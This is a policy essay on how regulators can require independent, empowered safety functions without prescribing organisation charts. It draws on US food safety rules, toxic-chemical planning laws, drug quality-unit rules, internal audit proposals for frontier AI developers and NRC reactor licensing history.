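Under a functional requirement, a firm may have to analyse its hazards, act on what it finds, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show why the choice matters. Planning costs the firm Cp and reveals M, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Before planning, the firm knows only the expected value, E(M). Without regulation, it plans if E(M) is greater than Cp, and carries out the plan if M is positive.

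In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it, and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing worth doing. E(M) is therefore $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to act on what it finds, and planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost the firm $2 million to fix and benefit only the public if fixed. E(M) falls to minus $100,000. The firm stops planning, and the public loses even the improvements that the firm would have made for its own benefit.

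The same could happen to a developer that must fix every dangerous property it discovers but has no duty to test for them. The remedy is to penalise failure to test. If planning costs $50,000, the expected penalty for not planning has to exceed $150,000 before the firm will plan. The firm must also expect to lose more than $2 million by leaving the danger unfixed, which requires a fine of more than $20 million if the regulator catches one such failure in ten.

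Coglianese and Lazer think most industries need both a duty to plan and a duty to carry out the plan, because firms lack sufficient reason to plan or to carry out costly plans. They also point out that a firm forced to plan may write a plan that is cheap to follow, or leave out hazards that an inspector would never notice. A regulator therefore needs to see both the plan and the data behind it. These requirements go further than a general duty to be safe, but they don't require the firm to have a particular post.

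### Enforcing a vague duty

The most common objection to functional requirements is that nobody can enforce them. If a rule requires "appropriate" procedures, the firm and the inspector can disagree, in good faith or bad, about what that means. Coglianese and Lazer expect vague duties to make some inspectors easier to capture, since an inspector who wants to please a firm can interpret the rule in the firm's favour.

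American food safety rules from the late 1990s show how badly rules that specify only functions can work when inspections are limited. They require each processor to identify the hazards in its plant, find the points where it can control them, set a limit at each point and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and looked at one product line each time. In about half of the visits that line wasn't running, so the inspector only read the paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

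The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant under its jurisdiction, yet when it reviewed 47 of the plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. Of those, 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis. The resident inspectors could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but they didn't know enough about microbes to tell whether the plan was sound. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the conditions that favour management-based regulation can also make good management hard for a regulator to recognise.

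Still, under a rule requiring a Head of Food Safety, the same inspectors could have confirmed that the post was filled while the hazard analysis stayed incomplete. Food also got safer, with Salmonella in the department's samples falling by between about 10% and 60%, depending on the product. This before-and-after comparison had no group of unregulated plants, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

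A regulator can make a functional requirement precise without dictating the firm's structure. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to evaluate "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs". The federal rule on chemical accidents is much more specific, listing what a plant's operating instructions must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown and the consequences of departing from normal conditions. An inspector can check the instructions against that list almost as easily as checking whether a required post is filled. Regulators can also keep the binding rule general and publish detailed guidance that firms may depart from, although too much detail would remove the flexibility that justified the approach.

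Reviewing each firm's own plan is also easier when there are few firms. Two offices of the Department of Agriculture said they might need five more years to review every plan in their area, and the federal rule on chemical accidents covers more than 15,000 facilities. A regulator with a dozen developers could read every plan before a firm carried it out and question the people who wrote it. It would need a small staff of experts instead of thousands of inspectors, and it would have to pay them enough to stay. British nuclear and offshore inspectors already assess functions in this way.

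### Functions without an owner

Another weakness of spreading safety work across employees is that cuts to it are hard to see. Suppose twelve employees each spend a quarter of their time challenging safety decisions, which adds up to three full-time jobs. If their managers reduce that to 15% of their time in a bad year, the firm loses 40% of its safety review, but nobody has left, no department has closed and nothing shows in the accounts. A 40% cut to a separate safety department would at least be noticed and disputed.

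Supporters of functional requirements can answer much of this objection with change control. A licence can make cuts visible by requiring the firm to record the hours it spends on each safety function and to assess any reduction before making it. The British nuclear licence requires such an assessment for changes in resources. A licence can also require the firm to name an accountable person of its choice for each function.

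Requiring a named person to answer for a function partly concedes the case for dictating structure, because the licence then begins to prescribe a post. The concession is small, since the firm still chooses the person's title, department and superior. It is needed because a licence that required only that someone perform the function would leave that function exposed to this kind of cut.

### Pollution planning in fourteen states

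The best statistical evidence that management-based regulation can work comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes the law Massachusetts passed in 1989 as a compromise between industry and campaigners who wanted to ban many chemicals. The law requires firms to study how toxic chemicals move through their plants, write a plan to use less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it. Firms do not have to carry out the plan, but in an early survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

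Massachusetts firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999, but that figure alone isn't enough evidence that the law worked, because toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states that had no comparable programme.

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared changes at plants subject to these laws with changes at the rest. Toxic releases fell further at the plants subject to the laws, and those plants were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

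Following the same plants over time keeps plants that were always cleaner from distorting the result. But a state that passed a planning law might also have become stricter about pollution in other ways at the same time. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of law, notes that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

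Bennear compared plants that had to plan with plants that did not. Her result supports regulating management, but it cannot show that leaving structure open works better than prescribing it, because she did not compare firms that were free to organise themselves with firms that had to follow a prescribed structure. Massachusetts even prescribed one role, the certified planner.

Her result may not carry over to disasters either. A firm that uses fewer toxic chemicals often saves money, so it has a reason to follow its plan once it has one, whereas a developer that delays a dangerous product loses money. Coglianese and Nash report that most studies link environmental management systems, the internal rules that firms adopt to manage their environmental effects, to better environmental performance. But British sites with such systems had no fewer accidents than similar sites without them, despite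 better records and more training.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to frontier AI. An example of a principle is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and give firms more certainty, but they encourage box-ticking and are slower to adapt, so they go out of date.

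"From Principles to Rules" recommends that policymakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. It says the regime should probably move towards rules over time. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and the others could become more specific at different speeds.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions:

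- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly
- many safety practices are still new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

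Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they say, may have reason to prefer more rules. The case depends heavily on the assumption that regulators can judge developers' practices, because close oversight stops developers from abusing their freedom. The meat inspectors show how this assumption can fail, since they could not judge the plans in front of them. But officials who can't recognise a good plan are unlikely to write a good rule either, so their ignorance is a stronger reason to hire experts than to prescribe a structure.

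One objection to leaving structure to the firm is that discretion favours large incumbents. If designing and defending a safety organisation costs £2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a firm that earns £10 billion and 4% for one that earns £50 million. The large firm also talks to the regulator more often, and its habits may become the unofficial standard. But a prescribed department also has fixed costs, and a regulator that prescribed a structure would probably copy the large firm's. If the regulator instead published guidance on one acceptable structure, a small firm could adopt it without hiring lawyers to defend its own design. The problem is smaller for frontier AI for now, because laws that apply only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue exclude most small firms.

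A regulator can move from principles to rules without prescribing posts. A rule can set out a testing protocol in great detail and leave open who runs the tests. The nine safety practices that Schuett and colleagues consider, such as testing models and preventing misuse, are all activities for a developer to carry out rather than posts to fill.

Later law has partly followed Schuett and colleagues' proposal. The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In 2025 a voluntary code of practice added detail to those duties, which is roughly the move from principles towards rules that they had in mind. California's SB 53, also from 2025, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework that they write themselves. But no official has to approve the framework, so California has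 given developers the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommended with less of the close oversight they wanted alongside it. Representative Jayapal's proposed charter takes the opposite approach and would require a safety officer and reserved board seats from the start.

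## The mixed approach: required independence and authority, with the structure left open

Many arguments for prescribing a safety post are about what the post needs, such as a budget that production managers don't control and a superior who doesn't have to meet release targets. A licence can require those things for whoever does the safety work and let the firm decide on titles and departments. On the six-level scale this is level 3, a function with organisational properties. The mixed approach also requires the firm to name someone who answers to the regulator for each property. Supporters assume that firms differ in which departments they need, but much less in what makes a safety reviewer ineffective.

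### A unit that can reject any batch

Medicines regulators have worked this way for decades. A bad batch of medicine can poison people before anyone notices. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every US drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes for it under contract. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure that affects a drug's strength, quality or purity. It can review production records, and it must have adequate laboratory facilities and written responsibilities.

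The eCFR defines a "unit" as "any person or organizational element designated by the firm", so one person can be the whole unit in a small firm. The rule therefore fixes a set of powers but leaves open who holds them and whom the holders report to.

The EU prescribes more. The European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2013) require a manufacturer to appoint a head of production and a head of quality control who are independent of each other. The manufacturer must also have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies in a register, before each batch is released, that it complies with the law and the terms of the drug's authorisation. The Qualified Person must have the qualifications set out in an EU directive and can delegate the job only to another Qualified Person. The manufacturer draws up its own organisation chart, which must show these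 people's positions.

| | US rule on the quality control unit | EU manufacturing guide |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Not mentioned | Heads of production and quality control independent of each other |
| Authority to stop | Approves or rejects materials, products and procedures | Qualified Person must certify each batch before release; head of quality control can reject it |
| Resources | Adequate laboratory facilities | Adequate staff, money, premises and equipment |
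| Competence | Not covered in this section | Legal qualifications for the Qualified Person |
| Access to the top | Not mentioned | A process for raising quality problems with management |
| Protection from dismissal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Prescribed posts | None | Head of production, head of quality control, Qualified Person |

Requiring a particular post does not guarantee that its holder will be independent. Under the guide's wording, either the head of quality control or the head of production can also serve as the Qualified Person. A head of production in that role would certify batches made by their own department, and only a rule about independence could prevent this.

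The European Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The reform keeps the Qualified Person and moves the conditions for qualifying into an annex, as *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* explains.

### A unit that managers overruled

In a 2024 warning letter, *Wittman Pharma, Inc*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told a Florida maker of cough, cold and allergy medicines that its quality unit "lacked adequate authority". While the company was investigating discoloured tablets, senior managers reclassified the problem from "moderate" to "minor", and the company's own procedures didn't require an investigation of minor problems. The company disposed of the tablets and closed the case without finding the cause.

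The managers reclassified the problem so that an investigation was no longer compulsory, which meant they didn't have to overturn a rejection. NASA's managers did something similar when they treated the foam strike on Columbia as a maintenance problem. A licence that protects only the final decision on release wouldn't cover this, so the reviewer's authority has to extend to how the firm classifies problems.

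Giving the unit more authority would not have fixed everything at Wittman, because the unit itself had approved drugs for release before testing was complete. The FDA did not blame senior managers for those approvals. The company shipped part of one batch on 19 July 2023, took samples for microbial testing on 10 August and approved the test sheet on 23 August.

### Six properties and how to test them

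A reviewer is independent if they have nothing to gain from a release. An inspector can check most of this from documents that show who set the reviewer's last bonus and by what formula, who wrote their appraisal, whose budget pays their salary and whether they helped to build the product. The inspector can also check signatures. FDAnews describes an inspection which found that someone outside the quality unit had approved the manufacturing records for a batch of lidocaine cream and then released the same batch. The inspector should also check the incentives of the reviewer's boss. The EU guide separates the head of production from the head of quality control, but both could report to a plant director whose bonus depends on output.

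To test authority to stop a release, the inspector can start with the firm's written procedures, which in the lidocaine case left out the quality unit's power to approve and reject batches. The inspector can then list every hold and rejection and find out who lifted each one. If the list is empty, its significance depends on how many releases the firm makes. Suppose a conscientious reviewer would stop 5% of releases, each independently of the others. At a drug plant that makes 200 batches a year, the chance of a year without a single stop is about 1 in 28,500, so an empty list is strong evidence of a problem. A firm with three releases a year would have an empty list 86% of the time. There, the inspector could instead ask the reviewer to place a test hold and see whether anyone else in the firm can release the product despite it.

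Overdue work is a good first sign that a reviewer lacks resources, because the firm usually records it already. K.C. Pharmaceuticals, a Californian maker of sterile medicines, went on releasing products after it failed three trial runs of its filling process in 2024. These runs replace the drug with a nutrient liquid to show whether microbes get in. The FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026) also found that the firm had missed routine tests of how well its drugs kept, and had not investigated complaints properly in time. The FDA told it to give the quality unit "appropriate authority and sufficient resources", according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues*. A badly run unit will fall behind on any budget, so the inspector should also compare what the reviewer asked for with what the firm granted. A firm that refused three requests for staff while the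 backlog grew should have to explain why.

Where the law sets qualifications, as it does for the EU's Qualified Person, an inspector can easily check that a reviewer has them, but they don't prove that the reviewer can spot a bad batch. To test that, the inspector could give the reviewer an old file with a known flaw and see whether they find it, or read past reviews for objections that the developers had not already raised. In a field without settled qualifications, checks like these may be the only evidence of competence.

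A firm also can't fill a gap in competence with software alone. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* describes a manufacturer that told investigators it had not validated a process because its AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. The FDA replied that an authorised human in the quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces.

To check whether a reviewer has access to the board in practice, and not only on the organisation chart, the inspector can take a serious objection from the files, find when it reached the board's minutes, and compare the reviewer's wording with what the directors read. It also matters whether the reviewer ever meets directors without executives present. The EU guide calls only for a timely way to raise quality problems with "appropriate levels of management", which need not include the board.

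The inspector can check the reviewer's protection from dismissal by reading the contract to see who may dismiss the reviewer, and by asking the last few people who held the job why they left. Their pay and promotions before and after a major objection may also be revealing, but with so few people, the evidence will rarely prove anything. A licence could do better by requiring the firm to explain a dismissal to the regulator before it takes effect. The same duty should apply if the firm abolishes the job in a reorganisation, which is the usual way to remove someone without openly dismissing them.

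### Who answers for the properties

The reviewer can't be responsible for all six properties, because reviewers can't grant themselves a budget. The licence therefore needs to name a second person, an executive or director who is responsible for giving the reviewer money, access and protection. The European Commission does this in general terms by making senior management responsible for resources and for defining who has authority over what. Britain's Senior Managers Regime for banks goes further by assigning duties to named individuals.

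ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, shows why the second name matters. It is not a licence, since firms adopt it voluntarily and pay auditors to certify them. The 2008 edition required top management to appoint one manager as its "management representative", who looked after the quality system, reported to top management on how well it worked and promoted awareness of what customers required. The 2015 edition dropped the post but kept the responsibilities. Top management must still assign them, along with a new one for keeping the system intact during changes, but may divide them among several people.

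The usual explanation is that a single representative made it too easy for executives to treat quality as someone else's job. The 2015 edition gave executives more of the duty and let firms whose managers already shared the work stop appointing a representative in name only. The old post had never guaranteed much independence, because the representative could hold any other management job at the same time, including running production.

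The drawback of this change is that managers who share a responsibility can each assume that another is dealing with it. A licence that follows the mixed approach would let the firm divide the work, as ISO 9001 does, but would require it to name one person responsible for each part.

### Internal audit and the Three Lines Model

Someone also has to check whether the reviewers do their job well. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, has a popular scheme for dividing up this work, the Three Lines Model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the scheme and applies it to AI companies. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line supports the first with expertise, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in operations and tells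 the board whether risk management is working. In an AI company, the team that trains a model would be in the first line, the team that sets its safety tests could be in the second, and the internal auditors would check whether those tests can be trusted.

The model lets a firm arrange the first two lines in many ways, but internal audit must report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and be independent of senior management. Schuett explains that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells it about the size of the risks.

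According to Schuett, AI developers particularly need this independence because the people who test a model are often the people who built it. A developer may also have promised to pause if its safeguards prove inadequate, and since a pause is very expensive, everyone involved has a strong reason to find them adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read files.

He admits three limits. Internal audit causes friction and could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who look independent on paper. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. Studies he cites from other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but well-run firms are probably more willing to pay for good auditors, so auditing may not explain all of the difference. No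 frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function that anyone could study.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes up the practical questions that Schuett left open. Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) or the company's governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and stay relevant for longer, but they can find sound oversight on paper while the technical controls are failing. Equifax, the American credit agency, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it failed to patch known vulnerabilities before its 2017 data breach.

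It is harder to decide who should employ the auditors. Outsiders may see an in-house team as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company's systems and would need access to secrets the company is trying to protect. Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. They cite Monzo, a British bank that moved from outsourced auditors to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024. A licence that required only independence and access to the board could permit both of Monzo's arrangements, whereas one that required an internal audit department would have ruled out its earlier one.

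Timing may be the most serious problem for AI developers. Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out about every 110 days, so there could be three releases between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases, and gives only limited assurance. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from their own work to answer questions and find documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but lets them decide how to organise it.

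### Enforcing the word "independent"

The objection that vague duties can't be enforced applies to "independent" and "adequate authority" too, but the FDA has enforced requirements about authority. Its rules on the quality unit's authority and written procedures were among those it cited most often in warning letters in 2025, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. In 2019 it told a Chinese manufacturer that its quality unit "must be empowered to make final quality decisions", as PharmTech's *FDA Emphasizes Importance of Quality Unit in Warning Letter* reports. The agency didn't need an exact definition of authority to criticise Wittman, because the records showed what the managers had done. But frequent citations also mean that many firms still break the rules.

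Independence is harder to enforce than authority, because a manager who overrules a reviewer may leave a record, while a reviewer who goes along with the managers to protect a bonus leaves none. The FDA also acts late. Its letter to Wittman came more than a year after the company shipped the untested batch. K.C. recalled its products in February 2026, about 20 months after the first failed trial run. A drug company can at least recall a batch, but a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download, as Schuett points out.

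A regulator can define independence more precisely by listing facts that rule it out. A reviewer would not count as independent if their bonus rose with each release, if someone with a release target wrote their appraisal, or if they had worked on the product in the past year. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar cooling-off period for auditors who come from technical or safety teams. The American nuclear quality-assurance rule instead describes the pressures to guard against, which are cost and schedule. A licence could use both approaches. The list would settle obvious cases quickly, and the general wording would cover new ways of rewarding reviewers for approval.

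However, every item on the list takes away some of the firm's freedom. For example, if a licence bars anyone responsible for a release from appraising the reviewer, and the chief executive is responsible for every release, only the board can do the appraisal, so the licence has indirectly fixed a reporting line.

### How properties turn into a standard chart

Firms can also end up with the same organisation chart out of habit. American drug rules name only a quality control unit, yet a reader in BioPharm International's *The Role of the Quality Unit* (2017) asks how that unit differs from a "quality assurance unit". GMP-Verlag's *How are responsibilities split between Quality Control and Quality Assurance?* says manufacturers don't have to create two departments, though it may make sense for some. These questions suggest that the second department has become a convention, but they don't show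 how many firms have one.

The evidence from internal audit is stronger, since Schuett reports that most listed companies have adopted the Three Lines Model. He also notes that the law in other industries often states the requirement for internal audit only as an abstract principle, and regulators fill in the details in guidance. Firms that want to avoid disputes with inspectors will follow that guidance closely, and consultants will sell them templates for doing so.

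A licence that requires only independence and authority lets an unusual firm, such as a drug company whose quality unit is one person, go ahead and defend its arrangement when the inspector comes. If the licence prescribed an organisation chart, that company would first have to apply for an exception. Prescribing a chart does little harm if most firms would end up with it anyway and only one in fifty needs an exception. But in a young industry with a dozen firms that reorganise often, the exceptions could outnumber the firms that fit.

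Even if the licence leaves structure open, an inspector who has seen many firms organised the same way will probably distrust one that is organised differently. The regulator could guard against this by requiring every adverse finding to name the missing property, either independence or authority. An inspector could not then fault a firm just for having no quality assurance department, but could fault it for paying a reviewer a bonus that rises with output, because that makes the reviewer less independent.

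## Nuclear power: what happened when organisation charts were part of the licence

Until 1988, an American utility usually had to amend its reactor's licence before making even a small change to its nuclear organisation chart. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, had made the charts part of the licence (level 6). It also prescribed a new post, a new safety unit and the size of control-room crews. The charts caused trouble as plants and companies changed, but the crew sizes are still in force more than forty years later, which suggests that not all prescribed structures age badly.

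### A new post and a new unit after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The NRC responded in 1980 with a long list of requirements, NUREG-0737, which included having a shift technical advisor on duty at every plant. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. While the operators dealt with the alarms, the advisor was supposed to work out what was going wrong.

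The NRC expected that plants might no longer need a separate engineering advisor on each shift once they had better-qualified supervisors and better control rooms. In 1985 it let plants either keep the advisor or have a senior operator with engineering qualifications do both jobs. In *Operating Organization* (2014), a draft revision of a guide for its reviewers, the NRC still asked applicants to commit to one of these options. Plants therefore still had to have engineering knowledge on each shift, but they no longer had to provide it through a separate post.

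When one person is both supervisor and advisor, nobody provides a second opinion if that person settles on the wrong explanation. But a separate advisor who rarely runs the plant may know it less well, and the operators may not listen to them. The NRC let each utility weigh these problems and choose either arrangement.

NUREG-0737 also required new plants to have an independent safety engineering group. Its engineers, at least five of them full-time, had to work on site but report to a senior technical executive who was based elsewhere and outside the chain of command for producing power. The rule fixed both a headcount (level 6) and a reporting line (level 5). The engineers studied how their plant and others were running and recommended improvements. Like the safety office that NASA set up in 1986, the group reported to senior management but had no authority over operations.

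The group stayed in plants' licences for about fifteen years. In 1995, the NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* told utilities they could move the requirement into their quality assurance plan, a document the utility writes and the NRC approves. Utilities had often asked for such changes because detailed licence text got in the way whenever they reorganised.

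The plan had to describe the group's functions in about as much detail as the licence had, and the NRC said its review would be simplest if the utility moved the text intact. At first, nothing had to change for the five engineers. But a utility that later wanted a smaller group could propose a change to its plan instead of a licence amendment. The NRC's *Management and Technical Support Organization* (1999) still assigned an NRC branch to review how each applicant organised the group.

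The requirement for five independent engineers applied only to plants licensed after Three Mile Island, so a researcher could have checked whether those plants had fewer serious events than older plants without such a group, though the newer plants also differed in design and equipment. The NRC did not make this comparison in its 1995 letter. Its argument for moving the text was that utilities and officials would spend less on licence amendments where other rules already gave adequate control.

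### Why the charts came out of the licence

The technical specifications in a reactor's licence set operating limits, such as how much safety equipment must be working. Their administrative section used to contain one organisation chart for the plant and another for the company's headquarters. The company needed a licence amendment before it could introduce a new reporting line on either chart.

The operator of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina proposed removing the organisation charts from its licence as a test case for the industry, and a group of utilities with Westinghouse reactors backed the idea. The NRC agreed in January 1988. The operator of the Ginna plant in New York state had also applied by then, according to the NRC's *Issuance of Amendment to Facility Operating License No. DPR-18*. In March, the NRC offered the change to all power reactor operators in Generic Letter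 88-06.

The NRC's letter *Removal of Organization Charts from Technical Specification Administrative Control Requirements* (1988) gives three reasons for removing the charts. In the staff's experience, charts by themselves had been "of little help" in achieving the purpose of the administrative rules. Other parts of the technical specifications covered the important matters more directly, such as who commands the control room and how many people must be on shift. Plants had also changed their charts in many ways over the years while remaining adequately safe.

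The last reason is the most relevant to whether prescribed structures age badly, and the hardest to check. The NRC had approved each of those changes in advance, so it could not tell from them how reorganisations would turn out without outside review. The letter also gives no count of the changes and describes none of them. The staff may well have been right, since most positions on a company's organisation chart have little to do with safety, but they were relying on professional judgement.

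The NRC did not leave a gap where the charts had been. It kept the features that it thought mattered for safety and that no other rule covered, and required each plant's technical specifications to include them:

- defined lines of authority, responsibility and communication from top management down to the operators, which the company must document and keep up to date
- an executive with corporate responsibility for nuclear safety and the authority to make staff perform acceptably
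- a manager at the plant who is responsible for running the unit and controls the work on site that safety depends on
- a list of the posts whose holders need an operator's licence
- enough organisational freedom for the people in charge of radiation protection, quality assurance and operator training to be independent of operating pressures.

Most of the list is at levels 3 and 4, so the NRC moved down the scale but stopped short of specifying only functions. It still required two managers with stated responsibilities. For the staff who most needed protection from production pressure, it replaced a fixed position on the organisation chart with a requirement that they be independent.

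### What changed at Waterford

Waterford 3, a reactor in Louisiana, is an example of the new wording. *Issuance of Amendment No. 41 to Facility Operating License NPF-38* (Wigginton, 1988) replaced both charts with a page of text. Quality assurance staff, radiation protection staff and trainers "may report to the appropriate onsite manager", provided they have enough organisational freedom to be independent of operating pressures. A chart would have specified whom they reported to, whereas the new text allows them to report to a manager at the plant, who may well care about output, with the independence requirement as their protection.

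The amendment also shows how easily a functional statement can turn back into a prescribed post. The NRC had asked in its letter for an executive responsible for nuclear safety. Waterford's text gives the job to the "Senior Vice President - Nuclear Operations", so the company would have had to amend its licence again just to rename the post. Describing the role in the licence and putting the title in a separate document would have avoided this.

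Removing the charts changed who had to act before a reporting line could move.

| | Chart in the licence | Functional statements in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NRC | The utility |
| What the utility does first | Applies to amend the licence | Checks that the new line still meets the functional statements |
| What the NRC does before the change | Publishes a notice, invites comments, consults the state, evaluates safety and issues the amendment | Nothing, unless the change weakens a commitment in the quality assurance plan |
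| Where the new line appears | In the amended licence | In the next update of the plant's safety analysis report |

The utility applied to remove Waterford's charts on 20 May 1988 and got its amendment 60 days later, on 19 July, according to Wigginton. The NRC had said it would approve requests of this kind quickly, and neither the public nor the state commented on this one. Even at that speed, a utility that reorganised once a year would have spent about a sixth of its time under a chart it had already decided to replace.

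The NRC said that removing organisation charts from licences did not reduce safety requirements. That is a fair description of the requirements, because a utility could not drop its charts until another document held the same information in at least as much detail. But the NRC gave up its chance to object before a reorganisation took effect. It could have kept some of that control by asking for notice of the most important changes, much as Britain's nuclear licence makes operators rank reorganisations by their safety significance.

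### Quality assurance in "various forms"

The NRC already had a model for a rule that protects staff without prescribing an organisation chart. Appendix B, the level 3 rule on quality assurance at nuclear plants, dates from 1970. According to its first criterion, companies differ in how many people they employ, what work they do and where they do it, so the quality assurance organisation "may take various forms" as long as the people in it have the authority and freedom they need. Whatever the structure, whoever is responsible for quality assurance at a site must have direct access to the managers they need to reach.

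For 18 years, American reactors had both kinds of rule. Appendix B gave a plant's quality assurance manager a right to independence (a level 3 rule), and the technical specifications fixed the manager's place on the organisation chart (a level 6 rule). Wigginton reports that when the NRC reviewed the Shearon Harris proposal, it found that other rules, notably Appendix B, already covered most of what was essential in the charts.

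Appendix B has its own change control. Under the 1995 rule, a utility could change its quality assurance plan without prior NRC approval unless the change reduced a commitment in the plan. The NRC was then considering a petition to alter that threshold. A utility might have wanted its quality assurance manager to report to the plant manager instead of a vice president at headquarters. People could disagree about whether this reduced a commitment, so a cautious utility would have asked for approval.

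In 1999 the NRC amended the rule to settle most such arguments. A reorganisation no longer counts as a reduction if quality assurance staff keep the authority and freedom they need, including enough independence from cost and schedule. Replacing specific job titles with generic ones, or a detailed chart with a generic one or a written description, doesn't count either. A reorganisation therefore now needs approval only if it takes away some of that necessary authority or freedom.

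This avoids most of the delay that the charts caused, but the utility is the first to judge whether its own staff are still independent. A company that wants to save money by merging two departments has a strong incentive to conclude that they are. The NRC learns of the change from a periodic report and can challenge it then, but by that time the old department may no longer exist. Requiring short notice before a company moves quality assurance under a manager with production targets would be a small burden and would give an inspector time to ask questions.

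### How reviewers judge an organisation

A company that applies to build or run a reactor, or to take over somebody else's licence, must still convince the NRC that its organisation is capable of the work. The NRC's reviewers judge applications using chapter 13.1 of the Standard Review Plan. Applicants don't have to follow the plan, but they must explain where they depart from it and why their alternative is acceptable. The plan therefore works rather like guidance with an equivalence clause.

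Applicants still submit many organisation charts, which the NRC reads but no longer makes part of the licence. Under the 2014 draft for operating staff, they are asked for the title of every position, the minimum number of people in each, the make-up of the shift crews, the posts that need an operator's licence, and the résumés of managers and supervisors.

The NRC also does not expect the charts to look alike. In 1999 it told reviewers that there are "many acceptable ways to define and delegate job responsibilities", and its *Management and Technical Support Organization* (2016) gives similar advice. Reviewers look instead for ways an organisation might fail, such as too few people with too much work, poor control of contractors or unclear lines of authority. If a site will have several reactors starting up within a year or so of each other, they check that headquarters has planned for the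 extra load. The executive in charge of nuclear activities must not have other duties that could distract from nuclear safety.

These are judgements, and some of the criteria are worded that way. In 1999 the number of technical staff for a plant's first tests had to be "adequate in the reviewer's judgment". If a company already runs a reactor, the reviewer can test that judgement against independent information, for example by asking the NRC's regional office about the company's staffing. A newcomer has no such record, so the reviewer depends much more on what the applicant has written.

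In 1999 one criterion required the departments that design and build a plant to communicate "fully and frankly" with each other and with management. By 2016, according to the NRC, they had to communicate in "a searchable and retrievable documented form". The newer wording is much easier to check, and good records help investigators, but engineers can keep perfect records of meetings at which nobody mentions the problem. The regulator had made a functional requirement enforceable by replacing part of what it wanted with something it could measure. Anyone who relies on functional rules should therefore worry about paper compliance, which can develop even when no post is prescribed.

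The timing of the reviews is another weakness. Until 1999 the guide did not explain how to judge a company that wanted to take over an existing licence. The NRC's *Proposed Revision to Standard Review Plan (NUREG-0800), Chapter 13* (1999) filled that gap with a request for charts that highlight what the transfer will change. The reviewer assumes the existing organisation is acceptable, because the NRC approved it when it first licensed the plant, and concentrates on the changes. That saves work, but a plant may have reorganised many times since its first licence, and under the rules after 1988 the NRC approved few of those changes in advance.

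### The crew sizes that stayed

While organisation charts were being phased out of licences, the NRC kept exact staffing numbers for the control room. Section 50.54(m) of its regulations, adopted in 1983, sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. Licensed operators have passed an NRC examination, and senior operators are also licensed to direct the others. A site with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. A site with two operating reactors needs two senior operators and three operators if the reactors share a control room, or three senior operators and four operators if they have separate ones. Section 50.54(k) also requires an operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running.

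Both rules are conditions of every operating licence the NRC issues for a power reactor under its traditional procedure (Part 50), as the NRC's *Organization and Human-System Interface Considerations* (2024) explains. They are also conditions of combined licences, which cover building and running a plant, but in those licences they apply only after the NRC finds that the plant meets its acceptance criteria.

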